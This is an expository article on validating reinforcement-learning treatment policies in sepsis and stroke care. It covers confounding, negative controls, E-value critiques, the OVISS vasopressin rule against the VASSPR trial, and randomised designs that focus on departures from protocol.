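Reviewers can't tell whether a departure would have saved the patient. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI advice, calls the effect of treatment on an individual sepsis patient's outcome "largely unknowable". Reviewers may approve a departure only because it agrees with current opinion, or reject one because the AI has found something doctors don't yet know. They are more useful for explaining why the treating doctor acted differently. If they often give a reason the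 database lacks, such as a family's wish to limit treatment, the analyst has found a likely confounder and can try to collect data on it.

### Moving the policy to other hospitals

The eRI test also checked whether a policy learned in one hospital works in others. It was demanding in some ways, since it included units in both teaching and ordinary hospitals. But Komorowski and colleagues had to exclude 331 of the 459 units because of poor data, and they used death in hospital as the outcome because eRI had no data on deaths within 90 days. In Boston, the plot of mortality against dose gaps had a different shape, which they attribute mainly to the much smaller number of patients there.

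A false gain can reappear at any hospital where doctors have the same habits. The useless drug seemed to raise survival by 18 points because doctors gave it early to 80% of robust patients and 20% of frail ones. At a hospital where doctors gave it early to 60% of robust patients and 40% of frail ones, the gain would shrink to 6 points. Repeating an analysis is therefore most informative at hospitals whose doctors make decisions differently. If the gain changes with the doctors' habits while the patients stay much the same, confounding is a likely explanation.

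Across 20 Korean stroke centres, Rhee found that the correlation between an AI policy's estimated gain and doctors' agreement with the AI shrank from −0.495 (p = 0.027) to −0.026 after adjusting the outcome score for how ill patients were on arrival. The unadjusted correlation had looked like good evidence for the policy because the estimated gain was largest where doctors agreed with the AI least, as one would expect if those hospitals had the most to learn from it.

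Policies can also become outdated. A policy that Rhee trained on stroke records from before a 2018 guideline change matched only 65.4% of doctors' actions after it. Changes in practice can also make AI tools for sepsis less accurate, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. Moving a policy from intensive care to an emergency department would be a bigger change. *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) describes emergency departments as more stressful and less specialised in sepsis, so doctors there may have different reasons for the same action.

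### Changing the settings and shuffling the doses

Another check is to repeat the training with different but equally reasonable settings. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, did this with records from 7,956 sepsis patients. They changed one setting at a time: whether the patient's summary included past treatment, the length of the time step, the reward, the type of network that compressed the patient's history, and the random numbers that started the training. They compared the doses each policy recommended because they considered estimates of value too unreliable. Every change affected the recommendations.

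The random starting point for training contains no medical information, so if changing it changes the advice, at least some of that advice is arbitrary. Stable advice would be more reassuring, but Lu and colleagues point out that any remaining errors would then probably come from the usual problems of observational studies, such as unrecorded confounders. Every version of the policy learns from the same doctors' decisions and can inherit the same bias.

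Park and colleagues tested whether sepsis records contain a usable signal about doses. They trained models on data from 33,779 intensive-care patients to predict changes in three severity scores over the next 6, 12 or 18 hours. They gave the models the true doses, doses shuffled among patients, or no doses. The predictions were about equally accurate in all three cases, with average errors differing by no more than 0.1 standard deviations for one score and 0.05 for the other two.

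This result makes it harder to believe that better doses would prevent most sepsis deaths, but it doesn't show that doses are unimportant. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have failed to use the dose information. Treatment could also affect survival without changing a severity score within 18 hours. Even if the true doses had given better predictions, that would not have ruled out confounding, because a doctor may give a high dose after seeing something worrying at the bedside.

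### Taking prognosis out of the outcome

Rhee's stroke study is a detailed example of an apparent gain that disappeared under testing. It covers 44,894 patients, five families of algorithms and 14 ways of scoring outcomes, though Rhee did not test every combination. In a first comparison using one common score, none of the families did better than the doctors. The later tests of the score used only conservative Q-learning.

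The usual score depended mainly on disability three months after the stroke, which doctors grade from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided the grade by 6 and counted it as a loss, with an extra penalty for death and a small bonus for near-full recovery. On this score, fitted Q evaluation gave the AI policy a gain of +0.0069 over the doctors (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for patients who got markedly worse within 72 hours raised the gain to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002), which is still only 6% of one grade of disability.

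Rhee then asked how much of the gain came from how ill patients were at the start. A model predicted each patient's grade from 743 non-treatment characteristics recorded at baseline and explained 70% of the variation. Rhee subtracted the predicted grade from the actual one, so a patient with a predicted grade of 4 who ended at 3 now counted as a success, while one with a predicted grade of 1 who ended at 1 counted as neutral. Rhee also subtracted each patient's predicted risk of early worsening from the actual outcome.

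| Penalty for early worsening | Gain with recorded grade | Gain with prognosis subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| As recorded | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Predicted risk subtracted | not reported | +0.0025 |

The first two rows form a factorial test, which varies two features of the score separately and together:

1. Without the penalty, subtracting prognosis from the grade lowers the gain by 0.0036.
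2. With the penalty, the same change lowers it by 0.0166.
3. The average of the two is 0.0101 (p = 0.001), which happens to equal the largest gain.
4. The difference between them is 0.0130 (p = 0.004), so the penalty makes the problem worse. Rhee's explanation is that severe strokes lead both to early worsening and to lasting disability, so the score counts severity twice.

With prognosis subtracted from both parts of the score, the gain was +0.0025 (p = 0.291). Rhee reports that the change to the grade accounts for 218.6% of the total fall, but this percentage does not measure how much of the original gain was bias. It exceeds 100% because the change to the grade took the gain from +0.0101 to −0.0065, and the second change then raised it to +0.0025.

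Besides adjusting for prognosis, the new score left out the extra penalty for death and the bonus for near-full recovery, which could account for part of the fall in the gain. Rhee's one-year analysis avoids this problem because its two final scores differ only in what Rhee subtracted from the grade, and the gain disappeared there too. The AI policy changed along with the score, and its effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5% of the patients. The comparison therefore mixes a change in the policy with a change in how Rhee evaluated it. Evaluating one fixed policy with both scores would separate the two.

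### Why the E-value missed it

The +0.0101 gain had an E-value of 18.37, which seems to mean that only an extraordinarily strong hidden factor could explain it away. Rhee says the E-value failed to reveal the bias from stroke severity because it concerns factors missing from the records, whereas severity was recorded and biased the result through the outcome score.

The calculation is also questionable. An E-value starts from a risk ratio, and Rhee had a difference in average scores, so Rhee converted it:

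risk ratio = exp(gain ÷ standard error)

This E-value grows as the estimate becomes more precise, even if the gain stays the same. In Rhee's figures, the E-value for the same gain is 18 if three of the 15 cross-validation results count as independent, 36 if five do and 302 if all 15 do, because the standard error depends on that count. VanderWeele and Ding, who introduced the E-value, suggest a different method for continuous outcomes, which approximates the risk ratio as exp(0.91 × d), where d is the difference in standard deviations. A gain of 0.0101 is about 0.06 grades, or 0.036 standard deviations, which gives a risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. By that measure, a very weak hidden factor could explain the gain.

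### What subtracting prognosis can hide

Rhee describes the subtraction as a diagnostic stress test, not an estimate of the treatment's effect. The subtraction can remove real benefit along with bias. If nearly all patients of a certain type receive a helpful drug, a model will attribute their good outcomes to their characteristics instead of the drug. This was a serious risk because about 90% of the stroke patients received a statin.

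Rhee tested the subtraction on artificial outcomes in which statins lowered disability by a known amount. The analysis recovered about three-quarters of the true effect, and losing a quarter is not enough to explain the fall from +0.0101 to +0.0025. But when the true effect was zero, the analysis found a difference of −0.026 grades. A lower grade means less disability, so this error is a small false benefit, although Rhee calls it conservative. The false benefit is larger than the AI policy's remaining gain of 0.015 grades, but it concerns only statins.

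Rhee also compared patients with and without statins using a simpler method, without reinforcement learning. Subtracting prognosis cut the apparent benefit by 75%, from 0.21 grades to 0.05. The drop seems to confirm the main result, but the 75% figure is hard to rely on because an appendix gives the unadjusted benefit as only 0.006 grades for what appears to be the same analysis.

The study has one author, who works for a medical AI company, and uses one national registry. Nobody has yet used other data to validate its checklist for evaluating AI policies. The basic test is still worth copying. The subtraction should leave the true difference between two policies unchanged, so if the estimated difference changes a lot, something is wrong with the estimate. An estimate that stays the same could still be wrong, because the prediction uses only recorded characteristics. In the frailty example,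 every patient would have the same predicted survival of 75%, and the useless drug would keep its 18-point advantage.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero. If the analysis finds an effect anyway, the same bias may be present in the main result.

With a negative control outcome, the analyst keeps the treatment and replaces the outcome with something the treatment cannot affect. Suppose 10% of the robust patients in the frailty example and 30% of the frail ones had an emergency admission in the year before they became ill. The early-treatment group is 80% robust, so 14% of it had such an admission, compared with 26% of the other group. The drug can't have caused this 12-point difference, because the admissions happened before anyone took it. The difference shows that the groups were different from the start, even though nobody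 recorded frailty.

A negative control exposure keeps the outcome but replaces the treatment with an action that doctors choose for similar reasons and that cannot affect the outcome. On the first day, for example, doctors might book a clinic visit three months ahead for patients they expect to survive. The booking can't change who survives the next 28 days. But if doctors booked visits for 80% of robust patients and 20% of frail ones, booking would appear to raise survival by 18 points, the same apparent gain as the drug's.

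For an AI policy, the analyst needs to run the control through the whole analysis, using the same time steps, weights and adjustments as for the real outcome. The analyst should choose the control before seeing the results and leave it out of the adjustment, since adjusting for past admissions would remove the difference the control is meant to detect. The false effect on the control may not be the same size as the bias in the real outcome. Frailty produced a false effect of 12 points on past admissions and a bias of 18 points in survival because it affects the two differently.

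A reassuring result doesn't rule out bias. Past admissions might reflect frailty but not a family's wish to limit treatment, so the control would miss that confounder. A small study might also fail to detect a difference because its estimate is too imprecise. Rhee, for example, compared disability among 13,387 patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) at 15 hospitals before and after the hospitals adopted newer anticoagulants. The analysis passed a placebo check, but the p-value for an effect on the chance of a good recovery ranged from 0.021 to 0.757 depending on how Rhee calculated it.

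Similar checks can rule out an instrument. Rhee considered using each hospital's rate of anticoagulant prescribing as an instrument, assuming it affected patients only through the drug. But 10 of 28 recorded characteristics that should have been unrelated to the rate were related to it. Chance alone would produce one or two, so Rhee rejected the instrument.

### Questions a trial has already answered

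Analysts can also test their method on a question that a randomised trial has already answered. They use the same database, adjustments and estimator as for the AI policy, and check whether they get the trial's result. In sepsis, comparing blood-pressure targets would be a good choice. Komorowski and colleagues note that randomised trials had found no difference in mortality between targets. If the method applied to old records showed a higher target saving many lives, analysts would have reason to distrust its estimate for an AI policy.

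Rhee's results show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. Among 32,583 stroke patients, those who received two antiplatelet drugs had a slightly lower death rate (hazard ratio 0.938, p = 0.001). Rhee calls this consistent with two large trials, CHANCE and POINT. But the main benefit in those trials was fewer new strokes, 8.2% against 11.7% in CHANCE, and neither found fewer deaths. New strokes were the outcome the trials were designed to measure, and in Rhee's data they were no less common with two drugs. The trials enrolled different patients, people with minor strokes, and started treatment within a day, which may explain some of the disagreement.

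The same analysis found that anticoagulants increased recurrence by 1 percentage point in patients with atrial fibrillation (p = 0.019). Rhee attributes this to confounding, because the treated patients had more severe strokes and only 527 patients went without the drugs. That is probably right, but if researchers accept results that agree with trials and blame confounding for those that don't, the method can never fail the test. The failure with anticoagulants should lower confidence in the method's other results.

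To make the test fair, analysts should choose the trial, the outcome and the acceptable margin of error before running the analysis. They also need enough data to reveal a wrong answer. If a trial found no effect and the records yield an estimated benefit of 2 points with an interval from −8 to 12, the two results agree, but they would also agree if the method were biased by several points.

Success on one question may not carry over to another. Doctors may choose a blood-pressure target by habit but start vasopressin early because of something they see at the bedside. In that case, only the vasopressin comparison would be confounded. The best benchmark is a decision that the same doctors make about similar patients for similar reasons. Novel departures are the hardest to benchmark, because the closest trials will usually have tested treatments that doctors already use.

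## An AI rule for early vasopressin and a trial of earlier use

OVISS, a published AI policy for giving vasopressin in septic shock, departs from the established protocol. VASSPR, a large randomised trial in Utah and Idaho, tested a closely related question by comparing earlier and later vasopressin. Its results came out in October 2026 and showed no gain in survival from starting earlier.

### What the guidelines say about timing

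The 2026 sepsis guideline from Prescott and colleagues contains 129 statements, 46 of them on matters earlier editions did not address. The timing of vasopressin is still unsettled, and specialists describe the existing advice differently. The review *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* gives the guideline threshold as a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial states that the guidelines define no evidence-based threshold. Both descriptions fit the 2021 edition, which based its range on expert practice.

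The range also gives doctors a lot of discretion over when to add vasopressin. *Early multimodal vasopressor strategy in septic shock (TRICYCLE)*, the protocol for a trial of early drug combinations, describes the usual approach for its comparison group. Doctors raise norepinephrine in steps of 0.05 to 0.1 and may add vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose is anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5, so one doctor could start vasopressin as many as five steps before another.

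Earlier randomised evidence suggested that starting vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses might be better. The VASST trial compared norepinephrine plus vasopressin with norepinephrine alone in 778 patients. *Timing of vasoactive agents and corticosteroid initiation in septic shock* reports that 35.4% of the vasopressin group and 39.3% of the norepinephrine group had died after 28 days, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Among patients with milder shock, who were on less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute (about 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute for a 75-kilogram person), 26.5% of the vasopressin group and 35.7% of the norepinephrine group had died (p = 0.05).

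That subgroup result is weak support for starting vasopressin early. A test of whether the drug's effect differed between milder and more severe shock gave p = 0.10. VASST also compared vasopressin with no vasopressin, rather than early with late use, and mild shock is not the same as severe shock treated early.

### What OVISS recommends

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained an AI rule called OVISS on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours after shock begins, the rule recommends starting vasopressin or waiting. They then applied it to the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

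| | Doctors | OVISS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median organ-failure score | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The departure is more about who gets vasopressin than about when. The medians in the two columns describe different patients, 3,186 in the first and 8,884 in the second. Many of the patients who would get vasopressin only under OVISS probably had milder shock, and their norepinephrine dose would have been low whenever vasopressin started. In one of the three outside databases, OVISS recommended starting later than doctors did, at a median of 5 hours instead of 4.

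Doctors gave vasopressin to only 2,362 of the 8,884 patients for whom OVISS recommended it. They started it in the recommended hour for 338 of those 2,362 patients, or 14%. The records therefore contain few patients who got vasopressin when the AI would have given it.

The reward used in training may also have favoured the drug. It combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, organ-failure score and norepinephrine dose. Vasopressin consistently raises blood pressure and reduces the norepinephrine patients need, so an algorithm could get a higher reward by recommending it for nearly everyone, even if the drug saved no lives. Kalimouttou and colleagues chose the weight of each component in advance. When they gave all components equal weight, the result was no longer statistically significant.

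### The size of the apparent benefit

Under weighted importance sampling, OVISS's average reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (interval 15 to 52). The researchers defined this reward scale, and its points don't measure lives saved. For the 628 California patients held back from training, the difference was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

In a concordance analysis, Kalimouttou and colleagues checked hour by hour whether each doctor's action matched the AI's, and weighted the patients to adjust for their recorded histories. The odds of death were lower when care matched (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

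ICU Management & Practice (2025) described the odds ratio of 0.81 as a 19% relative reduction in mortality, which is too high. An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio only when the outcome is rare, and about 41% of the outside patients died. That risk corresponds to odds of 0.41/0.59 = 0.69. Multiplying by 0.81 gives odds of 0.56, or a risk of 36%, so the risk ratio is 0.88, or 12% fewer deaths. Taking the square root of the odds ratio, a common shortcut for frequent outcomes, gives 0.90. Both conversions are rough because the analysis worked hour by hour, but either one puts the apparent benefit at 4 or 5 deaths avoided per 100 patients, compared with almost 8 for a true 19% reduction.

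### How little confounding it would take

The shortcut also explains the E-value of 1.46 that Kalimouttou and colleagues report in the OVISS paper. Inverting 0.90 gives 1.11, and the formula gives 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. Treating the odds ratio as a risk ratio would give 1.77. For the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect, an odds ratio of 0.91, the same steps give only 1.27.

Hidden factors with risk ratios of 1.46 are easy to find in intensive care. Suppose the timing of vasopressin made no difference, and 37% of patients died whether or not their care matched the AI's recommendation. The exception was 6% of the non-matching group, who had moved to comfort care, so doctors withheld the drug and all of them died. Mortality in that group would be 0.06 × 100 + 0.94 × 37 = 41%. If the analyst could not identify the comfort-care patients, the difference between 37% and 41%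 would look like a benefit of following OVISS.

Other possible confounders include where the infection was and how soon doctors dealt with its source, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues note that they had no data on either. They also suggest that early vasopressin may reflect closer monitoring and more vigilant doctors, and they list this among the ways the rule might improve outcomes. This is better described as confounding, because if vigilance was saving the patients, a hospital would not get the same benefit by having an AI recommend vasopressin.

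### The safeguards in the OVISS study

The researchers ran two negative controls. For the first, they replaced death with a meaningless outcome, whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour. Matching the AI had no clear association with it (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). This result was expected, but it would also be expected with severe confounding. Frailty, for instance, makes patients more likely to die, but there is no reason it would make them die in odd hours. The check might catch a programming error but not confounding of this kind.

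The second control replaced OVISS with a rule that starts vasopressin in everyone two hours after the onset of shock. Matching this rule was not associated with lower mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30), which is some reassurance that the analysis does not favour every rule. The rule is an odd negative control, though, because nobody knew that starting at two hours has no effect. If earlier vasopressin were better for patients in general, matching the rule should have been associated with lower mortality, so the result was early evidence, from the same records, against starting it early in everyone.

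Other checks weakened the finding:

| Change to the analysis | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Adding hospital and unit characteristics, Pennsylvania data only | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Giving later rewards less weight (discount factor 0.95 instead of 0.99) | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant |

All the intervals include odds ratios below 0.9, so these results are compatible with a modest benefit. But their statistical significance depended on choices that another team could reasonably have made differently.

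Kalimouttou and colleagues also repeated the analysis in restricted groups to try to exclude patients whose doctors had unrecorded reasons for their choices. The association persisted among patients for whom OVISS recommended vasopressin but disappeared among those whose doctors had started the drug within 12 hours. The disappearance may be due to chance because that group was smaller, but it is the group in which to look for a benefit from starting the drug at exactly the right hour.

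The three simple rules compared with the AI were too easy to beat. One started vasopressin when lactate rose above 4, another when norepinephrine rose above 0.7, and the third when blood pressure was still low after 12 hours. All three were associated with higher mortality than the doctors' decisions. But doctors typically started at a lactate of 3.6, a norepinephrine dose of 0.37 and 5 hours, so the rules would usually have acted later than they did. A fair comparison for OVISS, which started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, would be a fixed threshold of about that dose. Such a threshold might do nearly as well, because the four most influential inputs to OVISS were the time since onset, the organ-failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate, all of which doctors can see.

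### A stricter threshold that also looks good

A concordance analysis can also favour a rule that requires doctors to wait. de Nadal (2026), in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, studied 155 patients in an intensive-care unit whose protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25, and not before. Of the patients whose doctors followed the protocol, 30.6% died in hospital, compared with 52.6% of the others. After adjustment for factors including recorded severity and heart disease, the odds ratio for death was 2.27 (interval 1.08 to 4.85) when doctors did not follow the protocol.

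OVISS may well recommend vasopressin for a patient on a norepinephrine dose of 0.15, but this protocol forbids it. If we took both studies at face value, starting the drug in such a patient and withholding it would both save lives.

The published percentages are enough to work out who was in each group:

| What doctors did | Patients | Followed the protocol? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no vasopressin, and norepinephrine stayed below 0.25 | 63 | Yes |
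| Started vasopressin at 0.25 or above | 35 | Yes |
| Gave no vasopressin, although norepinephrine reached 0.25 | 38 | No |
| Started vasopressin below 0.25 | 19 | No |

Almost two-thirds of the patients whose doctors followed the protocol never needed much norepinephrine, so the protocol was easy to follow and they were likely to survive anyway. At least two-thirds of the other group either had shock severe enough to reach a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 or had worried their doctors enough that they acted early. Adjustment may not have removed such a large difference in a sample of 155, and de Nadal warns that confounding and time-dependent bias could remain.

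The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Both treat withholding vasopressin from a patient on a high dose of norepinephrine as a mistake, which could be correct. They differ on patients whose norepinephrine dose is below 0.25, and only 19 patients in de Nadal's study received vasopressin at such a dose. Nine of the 19 developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 5 of the 38 who reached 0.25 but did not receive vasopressin. These numbers are too small to show that early vasopressin is harmful.

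### A trial of two thresholds

VASSPR avoided this problem by having each hospital switch every month between the thresholds of 0.1 and 0.4, regardless of the patient's condition. Once a doctor had placed the order, nurses started the drug when the dose reached that month's threshold. Doctors who had not placed the order saw a pop-up alert offering it. The investigators chose both thresholds from the range of usual practice.

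The trial ran from February 2024 to July 2025 and included 3,959 adults at 13 hospitals. Europa Press, in *Sepsis* (2026), reported no significant difference between the groups over 28 days, with similar survival, time out of hospital and other measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early vasopressin. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concluded that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting the drug.

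This undercuts Natalie Achamallah's comment to CHEST Physician that the lesson of OVISS was to start vasopressin earlier. VASSPR is close to a direct test of that claim, and doctors' suspicions about their patients could not influence which group the patients joined.

The trial's kidney result is also hard to reconcile with the OVISS records, in which patients whose treatment matched the AI's recommendation had roughly half the odds of needing dialysis or a similar treatment (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.46 to 0.49). The trial's main secondary outcome was the number of days alive without such treatment. If early vasopressin halved the odds, the investigators would probably have seen a benefit, but Europa Press reported none.

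### Does the trial exclude the benefit OVISS implied?

A statistically non-significant result may still be compatible with a worthwhile benefit. Europa Press gave no death rates or confidence interval, but the trial's protocol contains enough information to estimate how precise the result could be.

The investigators expected 33% of patients to die under the higher threshold. At that rate, with 3,959 patients in two equal groups, the 95% margin of error on the difference in mortality would be about 3 percentage points, so if mortality were identical in both groups, the interval would run from about 3 points fewer deaths with early vasopressin to 3 points more.

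The benefit implied by OVISS has to be scaled down before comparing it with that interval, because only patients whose dose reached 0.1 could receive different treatment under the two thresholds. The investigators expected about 70% of patients to reach that dose, and expected 40% of those to die. The odds ratio of 0.81 would lower their mortality to 35%, and the risk ratio of 0.90 would lower it to 36%. Across all patients in the trial, that is a reduction of 2.8 to 3.5 percentage points.

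Even an estimated difference of exactly zero would only narrowly exclude the larger figure and would not exclude the smaller one. If the true reduction was between those figures, the trial had a 50% to 70% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The original plan was to enroll 2,050 patients to detect a drop of 5.4 points, which is larger than OVISS implied.

This assumes that every doctor followed the recommended threshold, but doctors could ignore it. Some patients' doses would also have risen past 0.1 and 0.4 so quickly that they got vasopressin at almost the same time under either threshold. If only three-quarters of the affected patients received meaningfully different care, the expected reduction would be 2.1 to 2.6 points, which is inside the margin of error. The protocol lists measures that would show whether care differed, including the proportion of patients who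 received vasopressin and the highest dose of other drugs they reached before receiving it. Without those measures, a null result could mean that early vasopressin doesn't help or that the two groups received similar care.

The same margin applies to Peltan's conclusion. An interval centred on zero would not rule out that waiting causes up to 3 more deaths per 100 patients, or that it prevents as many. Waiting also spares some patients an expensive drug.

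### Whether individual timing could still matter

VASSPR did not test OVISS itself. A quarter of the AI's recommendations came at norepinephrine doses below 0.08 and another quarter at doses above 0.45, so OVISS would have started vasopressin in some patients before the trial's lower threshold and in others after its higher one. The median dose was 0.20, so more than half of the recommendations came at doses above 0.1, where the trial's early group would already have been on vasopressin.

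Supporters of individual timing can argue that a uniform threshold of 0.1 is too early for many patients. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that outcomes in the OVISS data got worse when doctors started vasopressin even earlier than the AI advised. Suppose that, when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.1, OVISS would recommend starting vasopressin in half of the patients and waiting in the other half. If starting immediately lowers mortality by 4 percentage points in the first half and raises it by 4 in the second, the trial would find no difference, but a hospital that followed the AI would still save lives.

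That is possible, but the benefit and the harm would have to be about the same size to cancel out. A simpler explanation for the trial's result is that the drug's timing matters little. The evidence for individual timing comes from old records with the weaknesses described above. Few doctors started the drug in the hour OVISS recommended, and the comparison did not include starting at a fixed early threshold, so it could not separate the value of choosing the moment from the value of starting sooner.

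Investigators could use the trial's data to test the idea without waiting for a new trial. They would run a frozen version of OVISS on each patient's record as it stood when the norepinephrine dose first reached 0.1, before the two groups' treatment diverged, and sort patients by whether it recommended starting vasopressin or waiting. They would then compare the two thresholds separately among the "start" and "wait" patients. Since the month of admission decided the threshold, doctors' unrecorded reasons would not confound either comparison. If OVISS's recommendations are right, early vasopressin should help the "start" patients and harm the "wait" patients.

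Even this trial may be too small to give a clear answer. About 2,800 of its patients would have reached 0.1. With half of them in each group, the margin of error on the difference between the two effects would be about 7 points. The investigators could barely detect the 8-point gap in the example and would probably miss a gap of 4.

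## Testing the departure prospectively

Old records can make a case for a departure, but finding out whether it helps takes new patients. A cautious hospital works up to that in stages:

| Stage | What happens | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The software logs recommendations for current patients, but doctors don't see them | Whether inputs arrive in time, and how often the AI departs from the protocol |
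| Blinded expert review | Specialists compare the AI's choices with doctors' choices without knowing which is which | Whether the recommendations look safe and sensible |
| Pilot | Doctors use the AI with a few patients | Whether the system works on the ward and doctors act on it |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides whose care the AI guides | Whether patients do better |

### Silent running

*AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials because they show how a model behaves outside its training conditions without affecting anyone's care. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of AI for brain scans, suggests using them to check that a system works with local equipment and handles failures. For a vasopressin policy, the trial log would show whether the lactate result had arrived in time for the AI to use it, and whether the recommendation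 appeared before the doctor had to decide.

The log also gives the share of patients with at least one departure, which largely determines how large the trial must be. If the AI departs from the protocol in 120 of 400 patients, the share is 30%, with an interval of roughly 26% to 34%.

Running the AI silently can't show whether its advice benefits patients, because they get the care they would have had anyway. Comparing patients whose care happened to match the hidden advice with those whose care didn't would be another concordance analysis, with the same confounding.

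FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study of Imperial College London's reinforcement learning tool, which recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The planned enrolment of 15 may be enough to find faults in the software but not to detect a change in survival. A trial registered by AI Analytics as *Artificial Intelligence for Optimal Anemia Management in End-stage Renal Disease* stopped because standard practice at the site caused unforeseen problems for the AI tool. A silent run might have exposed these problems before the trial began.

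### Expert review and pilots

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested an insulin-dosing policy in most of these stages. They first compared its doses with an expert panel's for 40 patients. The AI's average error was 1.18 units, against 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate ones and 0.95 for senior ones. On this measure, a better dose than the panel's would count as an error. Having experts choose between two plans for the same patient is a fairer way to judge departures. Three experts who did this preferred the AI's plan to the treating doctor's 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% when they repeated the exercise at least two weeks later.

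Reviewers may also judge a recommendation differently if they guess it came from a computer. Syfrah (2025) lists a study that guards against this by randomising each written case to show either the AI's recommendation or the clinician's.

Wang and colleagues then ran a pilot with 16 hospital patients. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre over five days, but the pilot had no comparison group. Competent doctors would probably have lowered glucose too, since these patients were in hospital to get it under control. None had a severe episode of low glucose, but with only 16 patients, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 17%.

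Acceptance by doctors is similarly limited evidence. In a ten-patient pilot of CURATE.AI, a system that adjusts chemotherapy doses, clinicians accepted 35 of 36 recommendations and average doses fell by about 20%, according to EMJ's *AI Digital Twins Personalise Chemo Dosing, Reducing Drug Use by 20%*. The pilot was far too small to show whether the lower doses controlled tumours as well as standard ones.

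### Why departures should be the unit of interest

The simplest trial randomises each patient to the AI policy or the protocol. When the two agree, patients in both groups get the same treatment, so their outcomes add noise to the comparison but no information about the departure.

Suppose 40% of patients die under the protocol, and following the AI at a departure lowers that to 36%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), the number of patients in each group is

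n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates. With 0.40 and 0.36, n is about 2,300. If the AI and the protocol disagree for only 30% of patients and the trial randomises everyone, the average benefit shrinks to 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. The death rates are then 40% and 38.8%, and n rises to about 26,000.

Randomising only at departures doesn't save quite as much as these figures suggest, because the investigators still have to monitor patients until a departure occurs:

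| Patients with a departure | Total needed if everyone is randomised and analysed | Total randomised at departures | Total monitored to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,600 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 50% | 18,700 | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 30% | 52,000 | 4,600 | 15,400 |
| 10% | 470,000 | 4,600 | 46,000 |

Researchers who compare diagnostic tests face the same problem, since two tests often give the same result and lead to the same treatment. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* describes the solution, which is to randomise only patients whose results disagree. *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers* calls this a "randomised discordance trial" and gives an example in which it was nearly four times as efficient as a conventional design. The table shows a similar reduction at a 30% departure rate, from 52,000 patients to 15,400.

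*Diagnostic randomized controlled trials* warns that, in this design, staff who know a patient's results disagree may treat that patient differently or be reluctant to enrol them. With an AI, the software could show the doctor one recommendation without revealing that another exists. The paper also warns that patients with conflicting results may differ from other patients, so the findings may not generalise. That matters less here, because the AI would not change other patients' treatment.

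Investigators can also randomise everyone on admission, run both rules in the background in both groups, and compare only the patients who reach a departure. The diagnostic-test paper found that randomising before testing can be as precise as randomising afterwards and avoids selection bias. For a sequence of decisions, the comparison has to start at each patient's first departure, because early vasopressin would change which patients reach a second one.

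The plan must also specify whether patients return to usual care after that first departure or continue to be treated as the AI recommends. Returning to usual care tests only the one decision, while continuing with the AI also tests the rest of its policy.

### Randomising hospitals

Doctors who see the AI's advice for one patient may apply the lesson to the next, who might be in the control group. That would make the groups more alike and hide a benefit. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) advises randomising whole sites when doctors influence each other or when the AI's recommendations use up a resource that patients share.

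A cluster trial, which randomises hospitals or wards, needs more patients because people treated in the same place tend to have similar outcomes. The sample size grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ measures how alike they are. With 300 patients per hospital and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 4. The 4,600 patients with departures become 18,400, from about 60 hospitals.

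In a cluster-crossover trial such as VASSPR, each hospital alternates between the two strategies, so investigators can compare each hospital with itself. This removes lasting differences between hospitals from the comparison and usually reduces the number of patients needed. The weakness is carry-over, because doctors will remember what they learned from the AI after the hospital switches it off at the end of the month.

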